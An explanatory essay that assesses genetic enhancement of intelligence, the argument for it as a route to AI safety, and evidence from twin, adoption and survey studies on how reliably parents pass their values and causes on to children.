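# The risks of genetically enhanced intelligence: children's values and the limits of control

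## What germline enhancement is and why it is proposed

Germline enhancement means choosing or changing the DNA of embryos, eggs or sperm to raise a trait, in this case intelligence, above what chance would give. The germline consists of the cells that carry DNA from parents to children. A change to the DNA in these cells normally appears in every cell of the child, who can pass it on to their own children.

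The technique grew out of in vitro fertilisation (IVF), in which a clinic collects eggs, fertilises them in a dish, grows the embryos for some days and then transfers one to the uterus. Before the transfer, a laboratory can take a few cells from each embryo and read the DNA. Parents already use such tests to avoid severe inherited diseases. Selection for intelligence uses the same cells but requires a different calculation from the DNA. Embryo editing changes the DNA itself. A more radical proposal, still theoretical, is to breed cells in the laboratory through many generations before making an embryo from them.

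Some of the interest comes from parents who want a bright child, and some from a small group of researchers who think humanity needs far more capable people to survive the arrival of advanced AI. The risks depend heavily on the size of the achievable gain. A child who scores 6 points higher than a sibling is still an ordinary child, unlike a person more intelligent than anyone now alive.

### Polygenic scores

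Psychologists usually measure intelligence by IQ, a scale with an average of 100. Its standard deviation (SD), a measure of spread, is 15 points. About one person in six scores above 115, one in 44 above 130, and roughly one in two thousand above 150.

No single gene accounts for much of that spread. Differences in intelligence are associated with thousands of small differences in DNA, and a polygenic score is a prediction that adds them up. Researchers gather DNA and test results from a very large number of people. For each variant, a place where people's DNA differs by a letter, they estimate how much higher or lower test results tend to be with each extra copy. A person's score is the number of copies they have of each variant (0, 1 or 2) times its estimated effect, added over all the variants. *Building Better Scores For Embryo Screening*, from Herasight, a company that sells such tests,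 puts the number of variants at thousands to millions. The score can be calculated for an embryo in the same way as for an adult, because the embryo already has its DNA.

The usual measure of a genetic score's quality is the share of variance it explains, meaning how much of the spread in IQ goes with the spread in scores. Selection depends on the square root of that share, which is the correlation between score and IQ. A score that explains 12% of the variance has a correlation of about 0.35, so it is more useful for selection than the percentage suggests. *Embryo Selection For Intelligence*, a cost-benefit analysis based on the science of 2016 and 2017, found that common single-letter variants could account for at least 33% of the variance in intelligence scores, which sets a ceiling for scores built from those variants. No genetic score had come near that, and the rest of the variance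 comes from rare variants, upbringing, measurement error and luck.

### Choosing the best of several embryos

The expected gain from implanting the top-scoring embryo is a product of three numbers:

gain = selection intensity × accuracy of the score × spread among siblings

Selection intensity is the distance, in SDs, by which the best of *n* random draws beats the average draw. For ten embryos it is 1.54. Accuracy is the correlation just described. The spread is smaller than the 15 points found in the population, because embryos of one couple are siblings and draw on the same two parents. *Science fictions are outpacing science facts for polygenic embryo selection*, a critical essay on the industry's promises, gives the rule that siblings have half the genetic variance found between families. Half the variance means dividing the SD by the square root of two, and 15 becomes 10.6. For ten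 embryos and a score that explains 12% of variance:

1.54 × 0.35 × 10.6 ≈ 5.7 IQ points

That result holds only if the score predicts differences between siblings as well as it predicts differences between strangers, and it may not. Parents provide a home as well as genes, and a score trained on the whole population picks up some of the advantages of the home along with the effects of the DNA. Siblings share the home, so that part of the prediction doesn't help in choosing between them. King's College London's *what do polygenic scores really predict* defends using scores that mix the two for most purposes, but identifies embryo selection as the case where prediction within families is what matters. If the correlation fell from 0.35 to 0.25 within families, the 5.7 points would shrink to about 4. However, *Interpreting Polygenic Prediction of Cognitive Ability* (2026) reports evidence from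 two groups of siblings that a newly built score does capture direct genetic effects, so the loss may be modest for the better scores.

The gain is also an average. On the same assumptions, the part of IQ that the score doesn't predict varies among siblings with a standard deviation of about 10 points, nearly twice the expected benefit. Many couples who chose the top-scoring embryo would therefore have a child less intelligent than the one they would otherwise have had.

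Each additional embryo helps less than the one before. The table compares the formula's results for the 12% score with the figures in *How to Make Superbabies*, an essay by the co-founder of a company working on embryo editing. The essay evidently assumes a slightly stronger score.

| Embryos | Selection intensity | Gain by the formula (IQ points) | Gain in *How to Make Superbabies* (IQ points) |
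|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.56 | 2.1 | about 2 |
| 10 | 1.54 | 5.7 | about 6 |
| 100 | 2.51 | 9.2 | 10.5 |
| 200 | 2.75 | 10.1 | 11.5 |
| 500 | 3.04 | 11.2 | about 12 |

Nobody gets 500 embryos from IVF, and even 500 would not produce anything outside the ordinary human range. Large gains need another method.

### Editing, and repeated selection in the laboratory

Embryo selection relies on chance to bring good genetic variants together in one embryo, while editing adds them directly. *How to Make Superbabies* estimates that, with the data already available, 500 edits would raise a child's expected IQ about 50 points above the parents', compared with 12 points from selecting the best of 500 embryos.

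The difficulty is making the edits. The simplest method is to inject the editing molecules into a newly fertilised egg. He Jiankui, a Chinese scientist, used it to produce the first gene-edited babies, whose existence became public in 2018. The edits have to be made within about a day, because once the cell divides, an edit may reach only some of its descendants. The number of edits is also limited, because too many editing molecules kill the cell and it can repair its DNA only so fast. The essay puts the limit at perhaps five edits, which is enough for some diseases but would have almost no effect on intelligence.

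The essay proposes getting around this by editing stem cells. A laboratory would make a few changes, let the cells multiply, read their DNA and discard the damaged ones. It could repeat this as many times as it liked before turning a cell into an embryo. But stem cells in culture soon lose the ability to form a whole organism. The proposal relies on work published in 2023 by the biologist Sergiy Velychko and collaborators, who made more capable stem cells by changing one building block of a protein. No one knows whether that technique would produce healthy human embryos.

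Repeated selection doesn't require editing. Its most developed form, iterated meiotic selection, relies on meiosis, the cell division that shuffles a person's two sets of chromosomes and passes one mixed set to each egg or sperm. A laboratory would trigger meiosis in a dish, grow the resulting cells, score their DNA and keep those with the highest scores. It would then fuse pairs of these cells and repeat the process. Each round starts with cells selected in the previous one, so the gains accumulate, whereas the gains from selecting within a single batch level off.

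Tsvi Benson-Tilsen's *Overview of strong human intelligence amplification methods* (2024) estimates the effect of using this process to raise a polygenic score to 10 SD above average. A couple would need something like 10<sup>45</sup> embryos to find one with that score in a single batch. Intelligence would rise by less than 10 SD because it is only loosely correlated with the score. Benson-Tilsen took a score that explains just over 12% of the variance in intelligence, rounded the correlation down to one third, and estimated a gain of more than 3.3 SD, or about 50 IQ points. Once someone works out how to induce meiosis in cells that laboratories can keep growing, the process would cost very roughly $100,000 and take a few months.

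That figure is right only if the score still predicts well far above the range of the people whose data produced it, which is doubtful, and if the resulting cell can become a baby. Every cell carries chemical marks that control which genes are active. Eggs and sperm acquire a special pattern of these marks, and without it an embryo develops badly or not at all. Nobody knows how to give that pattern reliably to a cell grown in a dish, and Benson-Tilsen calls this the main bottleneck.

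An older worry is that evolution would already have made people more intelligent if it could have done so without serious drawbacks, so any large gain must have hidden ones. Benson-Tilsen offers several replies. A laboratory can select for intelligence more strongly than nature ever did. Some drawbacks that mattered in the past, such as a brain that uses more energy, hardly matter to people with plenty of food. Parents may also willingly accept fewer surviving descendants in exchange for intelligence. These replies show that a large gain need not be ruinous, but they do not identify the side effects of any particular set of genetic variants, which could be discovered only in children born with them.

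### Where practice stood in late 2026

Nucleus Genomics, an American company, began selling embryo selection for intelligence in June 2025, and Herasight followed within weeks. According to *Suddenly, Trait-Based Embryo Selection*, selecting embryos with Herasight's predictor would add 6 to 9 IQ points.

In November 2026, Radar Digital's *Nucleus Genomics offers embryo selection by estimated IQ* reported a larger figure, a projected difference of 14.3 IQ points among ten embryos. This figure, from a technical document that Nucleus published in September, is the expected difference between the highest-scoring and lowest-scoring embryos. Compared with an average embryo, which is what a couple would expect without selection, the highest-scoring one has an estimated advantage of 7.2 points, according to the same document.

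Both of Nucleus's numbers follow from the same kind of calculation as the one above, not from tests of children born after selection. The company's model explained about 19% of the variance in its evaluation, which gives a correlation of 0.44. With that correlation, the formula puts the best of ten embryos 7.1 points above the average embryo and 14.2 above the worst, within about a tenth of a point of the company's figures. So Nucleus has claimed a better score, based on evaluating the model on some 40,000 siblings of European ancestry in UK Biobank, a research database of British volunteers. Applying the result to a customer means assuming that the couple has ten usable embryos, that the top one leads to a birth, and that the model is as accurate for their family, which is uncertain for parents of other ancestries. With five embryos, the gap between best and worst drops to 10.8 points, and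 the advantage over an average embryo to about half that.

On 11 September 2026 the National Advertising Division, the US advertising industry's own watchdog, recommended that Nucleus change or drop several of these claims. Radar Digital reports that the division found the evidence did not show the company could accurately identify which embryo would have the highest adult IQ. This finding is unsurprising given a correlation of 0.44. Nucleus will appeal, according to The Biotech Times' *NAD recommends Nucleus Genomics modify embryo screening ad claims* (2026). The American Society for Reproductive Medicine had already concluded in December 2025 that polygenic screening of embryos was not ready for clinical use, and that traits such as intelligence fall outside reproductive medicine.

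Editing was further from the clinic, though research in 2026 removed one large obstacle. CRISPR, the tool that He Jiankui used, cuts both strands of DNA. Early human embryos repair such cuts badly, and in earlier experiments up to half of all cells ended up with chromosome errors. Base editing instead nicks one strand and guides the cell to change a DNA letter (The New York Times, 2026). In June, Jerabek, Kim and colleagues (2026) reported in *Efficient base editing and development in human embryos without chromosomal alterations* that they had used it on human zygotes, or one-cell embryos. They targeted two well-studied sites, the PCSK9 gene, which affects cholesterol, and the HBG genes, which affect haemoglobin. The two chromosomes carrying those sites were intact in all 117 samples from edited embryos.

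Embryo development depended unexpectedly on how the team delivered the editor. When the team injected it as RNA, which cells use as instructions to build the protein, none of 19 embryos got past the first few divisions. When the team injected the finished protein, 8 of 25 reached the later stages before implantation. Mosaicism, in which only some of an embryo's cells carry an edit, was a more persistent problem. It appeared at the PCSK9 site in seven of the nine embryos that the team checked cell by cell at the four-cell stage or later. Mosaicism also undermines safety testing, because researchers can't tell from a few sampled cells which edits the rest of the embryo carries.

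Dieter Egli, the Columbia University geneticist who led the work, told *The New York Times*, "We're not saying this is going to be used tomorrow in the clinics," as quoted in Reason. Scientific American's *Report of gene-edited human embryos sparks worries about the technology’s future uses* nonetheless cites scientists who feared that the United States was growing more accepting of enhancement. In May 2025, three professional societies in gene therapy had called for a ten-year moratorium on heritable editing, according to Live in the Future's *Two Labs Just Edited Human Embryos Without Breaking Their Chromosomes*.

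Companies are pursuing embryo editing anyway. Origin Genomics, which the entrepreneur Cathy Tie launched in New York in March 2026, says it will correct severe inherited diseases under the oversight of an ethics board. In September, *This startup wants to prove gene-editing embryos is safe* (Stein, 2026) described the company testing its technology in cells. Tie told an interviewer that the technology was "not ready" for enhancement but did not rule it out for good, in remarks reprinted in Genetic Literacy Project's *Why gene-editing babies is moral and certain to happen*. Bootstrap Bio, a Californian company, is more open about enhancement. It has been raising money to edit embryos either against disease or for desirable traits, according to Genetic Literacy Project's *‘Designer baby’ startup*.

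So parents could buy an expected gain of 6 or 7 IQ points. The methods intended to add 50 points were still proposals, and each included at least one step that nobody had carried out in humans.

### The argument from AI safety

Benson-Tilsen proposes increases of 50 points or more because of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with the full range of human mental abilities. Benson-Tilsen expects AGI to ruin humanity's future unless someone learns how to build it safely. In Benson-Tilsen's view, that will probably require solving philosophical problems, and the people now alive cannot solve them in the time left, which Benson-Tilsen put at some decades. Better tools and institutions help, but thinking happens in brains, whose ability varies with their genes. Benson-Tilsen concludes that humanity should create many people who can do what present researchers cannot, and calls this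 "the only way forward for humanity."

The target is 7 SD above average in cognitive ability, a level that chance would produce about once in a trillion births. For a child of average parents, the 50 points calculated earlier cover less than half of that distance. The rest would have to come from exceptional parents, better scores or stronger selection. Benson-Tilsen advises against going beyond 7 SD, arguing that each further change to the process that makes humans adds risk. Editing adults' brain cells looks less effective and might add 2 or 3 SD at best, since many of the relevant genes have already had their effect by adulthood.

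The argument depends on two independent claims. The first is that present-day researchers will fail. The second is that IQ, which Benson-Tilsen calls a very imperfect but sufficient proxy, leads to the kind of insight the problem needs. *How to Make Superbabies* concedes that many people with exceptionally high IQs never make a great discovery, though winners of scientific Nobel prizes tend to score well above average. More people with exceptionally high IQs would improve the odds of a discovery, but nobody can say by how much.

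The most damaging objection is how long enhancement would take. Biologists have grown working eggs and sperm from ordinary cells in mice but not in humans, editing at hundreds of sites does not yet work in embryos, and regulators move slowly. If these methods take 15 to 30 years to come into wide use, the first children would then need about 20 years to grow up and some more years to solve problems. Results would arrive in 40 to 50 years, in the late 2060s or the 2070s.

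Forecasts for AI involve much shorter timescales. In its "Q3.5 Timelines Update" (November 2026), the AI Futures Project, the group behind the "AI 2027" scenario, judged that AI able to replace the best human AI researchers will likely arrive in 2027, barring a substantial deliberate slowdown. A child conceived at the time of writing, in December 2026, would then be a newborn. The objection does not depend on the full 40 years, because even if every laboratory problem were solved tomorrow, childhood alone would take longer than the forecast allows.

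Benson-Tilsen's one-line reply, written two years before that forecast, is that there is probably time, and that delaying AGI helps only "if you have an out", meaning some way of eventually solving the problem. The first claim assumes slow progress in AI, which looks less likely now than it did then. The second is more convincing. If governments or companies halted the most advanced AI work for decades, they would need a way to use that time, and raising a more capable generation is a candidate. Without such a pause, germline enhancement would come too late to help with the first AGI, though parents may have other reasons for wanting it.

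If AI development were paused, or progressed much more slowly than forecasters now expect, the plan would leave a decision of the highest importance to people who do not yet exist, because nobody else could make it or fully check it. The plan's sponsors can choose a child's genome, but the child may not grow up to share their purpose. Advocates of the plan therefore need to explain what enhanced children will value, whether anyone can control them if they come to value something else, and what harm could result.

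## How parents' values reach their children

Parents who want an enhanced child to share their purpose have the same means as other parents. They pass on genes, teach, set an example, and choose where the child lives and who is nearby. Once the child starts school, they compete with teachers and friends for influence. Children resemble their parents in many of their values. We can't tell from the resemblance alone which of these influences produced it, and some of them might work differently on an enhanced child.

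### The channels

The usual terms for how beliefs and habits spread come from Luigi Luca Cavalli-Sforza and Marcus Feldman, who adapted the mathematics of genetics to the subject in 1981. Vertical transmission runs from parents to children, horizontal transmission between people of the same age, and oblique transmission from unrelated older people, such as teachers, to the young. Tamariz, Walker and colleagues (2026), in *Cultural transmission of attitudes and behaviours from parents, peers and grandparents*, describe vertical transmission as a stabiliser because it keeps beliefs within families. Oblique transmission can preserve a community's traditions when its adults all think alike, but it can also change many young people's views quickly when they admire the same teacher or celebrity. Children also influence their parents, as when daughters persuade them to shop with the environment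 in mind.

Genes also influence children's values. No gene makes someone a Methodist or a socialist, but genes affect temperament and personality, which show early in childhood and make some beliefs more attractive than others. A parent and child who both dislike disorder may arrive at similar politics with little teaching. Genes seem to have only a modest effect on which party a person supports, and a larger effect on how strongly the person identifies with any party. If the same is true of causes in general, a child could inherit the parents' zeal but devote it to a different cause.

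Teaching succeeds only if the child notices what the parents believe and then wants to believe it too. *The Role of Child Perception and Motivation in Political Socialization* (2021) found that children in households where politics matters a great deal recognise their parents' position more accurately but are no keener to adopt it. It also found that children who are close to their parents, or whose parents hold their values strongly, are more likely to want to resemble them but no better at working out what they think.

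Parents' example may influence children more than their instruction does, at least in religion. Psychologists call actions that would be a waste of effort for a nonbeliever, such as regularly attending services, "credibility-enhancing displays". *Cultural transmission and religious belief*, which uses data from the International Social Survey Programme, found that children of parents who practised visibly were more likely to believe. It also cites earlier work in which such displays predicted belief better than a religious upbringing did.

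Parents also choose their children's surroundings. A family that moves near a particular school or congregation partly chooses the child's friends and teachers. Tamariz and colleagues found signs of this in their Australian survey, where students' friends resembled the students' grandparents in religion, although most of these friends and grandparents had no obvious connection. Protestant students tended to have Protestant friends, and Jewish students tended to have Jewish friends.

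For the same reason, similarity between friends is hard to interpret. Friends influence one another, but people also pick friends who already agree with them. The same is true of couples, though *Intimate Partners' Political Influence*, which followed couples over time, offers evidence that women and men do change each other's party support. Parents have little say over that influence, which usually begins after the child has left home.

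### How closely children resemble their parents

Studies find the most agreement between parents and teenagers when they ask both to name their party or religion. Pew Research Center's *Most U.S. parents pass along their religion and politics to their children* draws on a 2019 survey of 1,811 pairs of one parent and one child aged 13 to 17. Among parents who were Republican or leaned Republican, 81% had a teenager who did the same. The figure for Democratic parents was 89%. Among Protestant parents, 82% had a teenager who shared their religious affiliation, compared with 81% of Catholic parents and 86% of parents with no religion.

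How much parents wanted their children to share their religious beliefs seems to have made little difference to whether they did. In a separate survey in 2022, 70% of white evangelical parents called this extremely or very important, compared with 8% of parents with no religion. Yet 80% of evangelical parents had evangelical teenagers, slightly below the share of parents with no religion whose teenagers also had none. In a country where many people have no religion, parents may not need to do anything for their children to grow up without one.

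Party labels make teenagers and their parents look more alike than they are, because a teenager who picked at random between two parties of equal size would match the parent half the time. If half the parents supported each party, Pew's figures would correspond to a correlation of about 0.7, where 0 means no connection and 1 a perfect one. That is still high, but these teenagers live at home, and some may hardly have considered the other party.

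The numbers are lower when older children answer detailed questions. Between 2020 and 2023, Tamariz and colleagues surveyed University of Western Australia students, who were 21 on average, and asked them to recruit parents, grandparents and two close friends to answer the same 27 questions. The researchers condensed the answers into eight scales.

| Scale | Correlation of student with parents | Correlation of student with friends |
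|---|---|---|
| Religiosity | 0.59 | 0.41 |
| Politics, left to right | 0.31 | 0.24 |
| Environmentalism | 0.30 | 0.29 |
| Health habits | 0.23 | 0.22 |
| Screen use | 0.17 | 0.23 |
| Social activity | 0.14 | 0.23 |
| Music | 0.10 | 0.12 |
| Reading | 0.08 | 0.11 |

Parents pass on their religion well, their politics moderately, and their tastes hardly at all. Cavalli-Sforza and his collaborators found nearly the same parental correlations among American students in 1982, 0.57 for religion and 0.32 for politics, so the pattern has held across forty years and two continents. The Youth-Parent Socialization Panel, a long-running American survey of parents, their children and later their grandchildren, also found moderate correlations in politics, according to *Intimate Partners' Political Influence*.

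Because students resemble both their parents and their friends, the Australian team estimated the two relationships together, using the 582 students with at least one parent and one friend in the data. For religiosity, the coefficient was 0.52 for parents and 0.27 for friends. For politics, the coefficients were nearly equal, at 0.31 and 0.30, and for environmentalism the friends' was slightly higher. Parents and friends together accounted for 44% of the variation among students in religiosity, 21% in politics and 17% in environmentalism. Grandparents' influence came mainly through the parents.

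Much of the remaining influence favours one side. The team also fitted a simple additive model, in which a student has a baseline chance of having a trait, plus a fixed amount if the parents have it and another if the friends do. "Religious" here means above the sample's average. A student with neither religious parents nor religious friends had a 10% chance of being religious. Religious parents added 42 percentage points and religious friends added 18. In politics, a student whose parents and friends were all right-wing had a 54% chance of being right-wing, while one whose parents and friends were all left-wing had an 86% chance of being left-wing. Parents and friends had equally strong effects in both cases. The difference came from everything else, including teachers, media, other acquaintances and the students' own thinking, which together favoured the left at that university at that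 time.

These figures come from volunteers at one university, more than 70% of them women. Students who persuaded their families to fill in a questionnaire may also be closer to their families than most students are. The survey can't establish who influenced whom, and some of the resemblance, especially in environmentalism, may come from children who changed their parents' minds.

Neither survey measured how well parents pass on the values they most want their children to have. Pew found that 35% of parents put high importance on passing on their religious views and 16% on their political views, and that both ranked far below honesty, hard work and ambition. No one measured devotion to a project such as making AI safe, either. Environmentalism is probably the closest of the eight scales, since it combines concern about a large danger with a readiness to act on it. If devotion to AI safety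 passes on about as well, the relevant correlation is closer to 0.3 than to 0.6.

### Separating genes from upbringing

Researchers divide the differences between people into three parts. Heritability is the share associated with genetic differences. Shared environment is the share associated with non-genetic influences that make children raised in the same home alike. The rest reflects measurement error and experiences that siblings don't share. All three describe differences within a particular population at a particular time. If everyone in a country had the same religion, religious affiliation would have no heritability because there would be no differences to explain, even though every child would have learned it from someone.

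The classic way to estimate the shares is to compare twins. Identical twins have the same DNA, while fraternal twins, like any siblings, share on average half of the variants that differ between people. Both kinds grow up together, so if genes affect a trait, identical twins should be more alike than fraternal twins. Twice the difference between the identical-twin and fraternal-twin correlations estimates the trait's heritability.

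Kandler, Instinske and Bell (2025), in *Sources of Differences in Right-Wing Authoritarianism and Social Dominance Orientation*, cite figures that can serve as an example. Right-wing authoritarianism is psychologists' name for a preference for order, convention and obedience over social change. In an earlier German study, after correction for measurement error, identical twins correlated at 0.88 on this trait and fraternal twins at 0.60. The textbook calculation gives:

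heritability = 2 × (0.88 − 0.60) = 0.56

shared environment = 0.88 − 0.56 = 0.32

the rest = 1 − 0.88 = 0.12

For social dominance orientation, a preference for hierarchies with one's own group on top, the correlations were 0.66 and 0.62. The same calculation gives a heritability of only 0.08 and a shared environment of 0.58. Such estimates are imprecise because they depend on small differences between two uncertain correlations. In a new, larger sample, Kandler and colleagues found that genes accounted for similar shares of the variation in the two traits.

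One known bias arises because people tend to choose partners like themselves. The parents of those twins correlated at 0.45 on authoritarianism. When parents are similar in this way, fraternal twins share more than the expected half of the relevant genetic variants. This makes the twins more alike, so the standard calculation attributes some genetic influence to the home. When the German researchers corrected for this, the estimated effect of the shared environment shrank. Most of what remained came from influences within the twins' own generation, such as mutual friends, and less came from their parents.

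A more basic dispute concerns the method's assumption that identical twins' surroundings are no more alike than fraternal twins' in any way that matters to the trait. Critics argue that identical twins spend more time together and that other people treat them more alike, which might make their politics more similar for reasons other than their genes. Smith, Alford and colleagues (2012) used a new data source to test purely environmental explanations of twins' political similarity and found little support for them. Their result makes it hard to deny genes any role, but it doesn't settle how large that role is, since even a modest bias would inflate the estimates of genetic influence.

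Kandler and colleagues studied 1,440 German twin families, including parents and ordinary siblings as well as twins. Including parents let them estimate how alike couples are and how much parents pass on other than through genes. Including ordinary siblings let them check whether twins are alike partly because they are twins. For authoritarianism, they found genetic influence, non-genetic transmission from parents, and an overlap between the two. For social dominance, non-genetic transmission from parents was negligible. After correction for measurement error, individual experiences accounted for 37% of the differences in social dominance but only 14% in authoritarianism. The researchers suggest that families have to agree about obedience and convention to live together, whereas attitudes to other groups matter mostly outside the home. The questionnaires had only four items for each trait,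 so the exact percentages are less reliable than the contrast between them.

Parents give a child both genes and a home that reflects those same genes, which geneticists call passive gene-environment correlation. Strict parents, for example, may pass on a disposition to value rules and also run a household with many rules, so the upbringing reinforces what the child already leans towards. Kandler and colleagues attributed about 17% of the variation in authoritarianism to this correlation, close to the 16% in the earlier study.

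Adopted children get their genes from one set of parents and their upbringing from another, so researchers can study the two influences separately. *Pre-birth Factors, Post-birth Factors, and Voting* does this for voter turnout in Sweden, where records cover adoptees, their siblings and both sets of parents. It uses the biological parents' voting as a measure of pre-birth influences and the adoptive parents' voting as a measure of post-birth influences. Adoption studies can underestimate the effect of upbringing, because agencies screen adoptive parents and adoptive homes therefore vary less than homes in general.

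*Parent Contributions to the Development of Political Attitudes* provides the most useful adoption evidence on values, because the children it studied were over 30. It compared 394 adoptive and biological families on seven political attitudes. For most of these attitudes, both parents had influenced their children partly through genes and partly through other means. Genetic effects were largest for religiousness and social liberalism, while the parents' environmental influence was largest for general political orientation and egalitarianism. Parents and children resemble each other most in religion, but a good part of that resemblance comes from genes, at least in adults, so a high correlation is weak evidence that teaching works.

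A newer method uses DNA directly. Each parent passes on only half of their genetic variants to a child. The other half can affect the child only indirectly, mostly by influencing what the parent does, so if those variants still predict something about the child, upbringing is the likely reason. *Genetic nurture in intergenerational transmission of substance use* (Luo, Trindade Pons and colleagues, 2026) applied this method to smoking, alcohol and cannabis, with up to 15,863 adults who had at least one parent in the data. For the amount people smoked, the effect of the uninherited variants was about a quarter as large as the direct effect of inheritance. The effects were small, and smoking is a habit, not a value. But the method avoids the dispute about how people treat twins, and it could be applied to political or moral attitudes if polygenic scores for them became good enough.

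### After the child leaves home

The balance between these influences may shift with age. In *Genetic and environmental transmission of political attitudes over a life time*, Hatemi, Funk and colleagues (2009) followed twins through childhood and adolescence and compared them with adult twins. They found no genetic influence on political attitudes before adulthood. The shared environment, including what parents taught, became much more important between the ages of 9 and 17. A sizeable genetic influence appeared in the early twenties among those who had left their parents' home, and it stayed stable through adult life.

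The usual explanation for this, which *On the genetic and environmental sources of social and political participation* sets out, is that adolescents live in surroundings their parents arranged, while young adults choose their own. Young adults pick friends, jobs and reading that suit their inherited dispositions, and these choices strengthen those dispositions. Small genetic differences that had no visible effect while they lived with their parents then begin to show.

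Kandler and colleagues registered a prediction that they would see the same change in their twins, who belonged to three groups with average ages of 15, 21 and 27. But the genetic share didn't differ significantly between the groups. For authoritarianism, the influence that twins shared with each other but not with their other siblings was negligible in the youngest group and substantial in the two adult groups. Kandler and colleagues think twins may discuss politics more as they reach voting age, and may have friends in common. The study compared different people at different ages, with too few in each group to detect modest changes, and authoritarianism is not the same as political opinion. Hatemi and colleagues' result therefore remains plausible, but it is less secure than it looked in 2009.

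Both studies allow that parents' influence may weaken once the child moves out, and surveys of religion show some weakening. In a 2015 Pew survey of American adults, 79% of those raised only as Protestants were still Protestant, 62% of those raised Catholic were still Catholic, and 62% of those raised with no religion still had none. The teenagers surveyed in 2019 were different people, so the two surveys don't track the same children as they grow up, but Pew notes that many people change or leave their religion between 18 and 29. Agreement between the parents also matters. Of adults with one Protestant and one Catholic parent, 38% were Protestant, 29% Catholic and 26% unaffiliated.

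Some parental influence lasts, however. The children in the adoptive families were over 30, and the homes they grew up in still affected their politics.

### One generation in numbers

A correlation can be turned into a forecast for a single family. Suppose that commitment to some cause varies in the population along the familiar bell curve, that the correlation between parents and children is 0.5, and that a couple stands 2 SD above average, more committed than about 98% of people. The best guess for their child is the correlation times the parents' position:

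0.5 × 2 SD = 1 SD

Children of such parents will vary around that best guess with a standard deviation of √(1 − 0.5²), or about 0.87. The parents are 1 SD above the best guess, which is 1.15 of these smaller standard deviations, so about 12% of children will at least match them. The average person is equally far below the best guess, so about another 12% of children will be less committed than average.

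| Correlation | Expected position of the child | Chance of matching the parents | Chance of falling below the population average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 (politics, environmentalism) | 0.6 SD | 7% | 26% |
| 0.5 | 1.0 SD | 12% | 12% |
| 0.6 (religion) | 1.2 SD | 16% | 7% |

Children can fall short of their parents' commitment even when nothing has gone wrong in the family. The parents became unusually committed through some mixture of genes, upbringing, friends, books and chance, and their child will repeat only part of that mixture. A child at 1 SD above the mean is still more committed than five people out of six. That would count as success for most purposes, but it might not be enough for a plan that needs people to spend their working lives on one problem.

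The calculation treats the couple as a single parent. If mother and father each correlate at 0.5 with the child and with each other, and each stands 2 SD above average, the child's expected position rises to 1.33 SD, but the chance that the child is at least as committed as the parents rises only to about 21%. These estimates all depend on the correlation found among ordinary families also holding for very committed ones, where a child can see the parents' cause more clearly and may also reject it more deliberately.

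### What an enhanced child changes

Nobody has studied the values of children whom laboratories selected or edited for high intelligence, so what follows is inference from ordinary families.

Enhanced children would still inherit most of the genetic influences on their parents' values. A child chosen from ten embryos still gets half of their variants from each parent, and even 500 edits would change only a tiny fraction of the millions of variants in human DNA. But parents and child would have less in common than usual at the places that were edited or selected. If some of those variants also affect what a person finds important, the child's values would differ from the parents' in a direction that nobody chose.

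A larger change might come from the child no longer fitting the home. In ordinary families, the parents' dispositions shape a household that tends to suit the child, because the child shares those dispositions. Parents with a child 50 IQ points above them would run a household suited to people like themselves. The child would probably look for better company elsewhere, in books, online or among older students. Most people start choosing their own surroundings as young adults, when they leave home, but a very able child could start at ten while still living there.

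Teaching would face a different difficulty, because a child of this kind would overtake first the parents and then most teachers in argument between the ages of 9 and 17. Hatemi and colleagues found that the family's influence on political attitudes builds up in those years. *The Role of Child Perception and Motivation in Political Socialization* found that more educated children were no better at recognising their parents' party affiliation, but appeared more likely to reject whatever they believed it to be. Education is an imperfect stand-in for intelligence, and the new friends and teachers it brings may be the real cause. The finding also concerns party affiliation, not moral purpose. Still, it points towards lower correlations between enhanced children and their parents. If a correlation of 0.5 fell to 0.3, the chance of matching very committed parents would drop from 12% to 7%.

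Higher intelligence could also make children more likely to keep their parents' values. A child who can test the reasons for a belief may hold it more firmly when the reasons are good, so parents whose beliefs are sound have less to fear from a clever child than parents whose beliefs don't hold up to scrutiny. There is also no obvious reason why intelligence should weaken affection, and closeness is one of the things that make children want to resemble their parents. Parents might reasonably concentrate on staying close to their children and worry less about persuading them.

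Friends would be harder to plan for. An enhanced child raised among ordinary children might find few equals and attach great importance to the first ones they meet. If a programme produced many such children and raised them together, they would naturally spend time with one another. The adult German twins shared influences on authoritarianism that their other siblings did not, perhaps because the twins had grown up together at the same age. A group of enhanced children might develop a common outlook in much the same way, and their parents and sponsors would have only limited influence over it.

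## What happens when parents raise a child for a cause

The plan to enhance children so that they will make AI safe requires a child to take up the mission, still believe in it at 30, and prefer it to the other careers open to a very able person. At any of those points, the child may fail or refuse to take up the parents' ideology (non-adoption). Nobody has yet raised an enhanced child for a purpose, but many parents have raised ordinary children for one.

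### Political households

Dinas (2013), in *Children with politically engaged parents are more likely to deviate*, found that teenagers from highly political homes were more likely than others to support their parents' party, but also more likely to abandon it as young adults.

The main evidence comes from the Youth-Parent Socialization Panel, which began in 1965 with about 1,100 American parents and their children in the last year of high school. Interviewers returned to the children in 1973, 1982 and 1997. Dinas then looked for the same pattern in two other groups. The first was 769 children of the original students, allowing a comparison between those aged 16 to 21 and those aged 23 to 29. The second was 710 young Britons who were living with their parents in 1991 and were interviewed every year until 2008. The pattern held in both groups, and the British changes came mostly between the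 ages of 21 and 28, according to a review by Milton Gaither for ICHER, a research centre on home education.

Dinas's explanation is that parents who often discuss politics teach a child both a position and an interest in the subject. When these children leave for university or a first job, they meet people with different views. Because they care about politics, they join in the discussions, follow the news and hear the best arguments against their family's position. Young adults who don't care about politics may keep the label they inherited for years because they seldom have to defend it.

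Several details fit this account. Universities lean left, and students from highly political right-wing homes moved left more than students from less political right-wing homes. The drift can also go right. When the civil rights movement turned the white South away from the Democrats, young Southerners from political homes led the move. Opposition to the Vietnam War accounted for about a fifth of the change in party between parents and children in highly political families, and had no significant effect in other families.

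Gaither raised a good objection to the American results. The parties changed in those decades, so a young Southerner who left the Democrats may have kept their parents' opinions. This objection applies less to the British data. A reader of the review suggested another explanation, regression to the mean, which is the tendency of extreme parents to have less extreme children. That would explain why the children end up less partisan than their parents, but it doesn't by itself explain why they start so close to their parents' views and move away later.

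The size of the effect is harder to judge. Gaither could not work out from the paper what share of children from very political homes eventually leave. Children can only leave a party they once adopted, so some extra departures are to be expected wherever more children adopt one. An earlier analysis of the same American panel found that teenagers who left home without a strong parental imprint changed their attitudes more in early adulthood. Parents' consistency also still seems to matter. Survey Center on American Life (2024) found that 62% of Americans whose parents always voted Democratic are Democrats today, and 57% of those with consistently Republican parents are Republicans.

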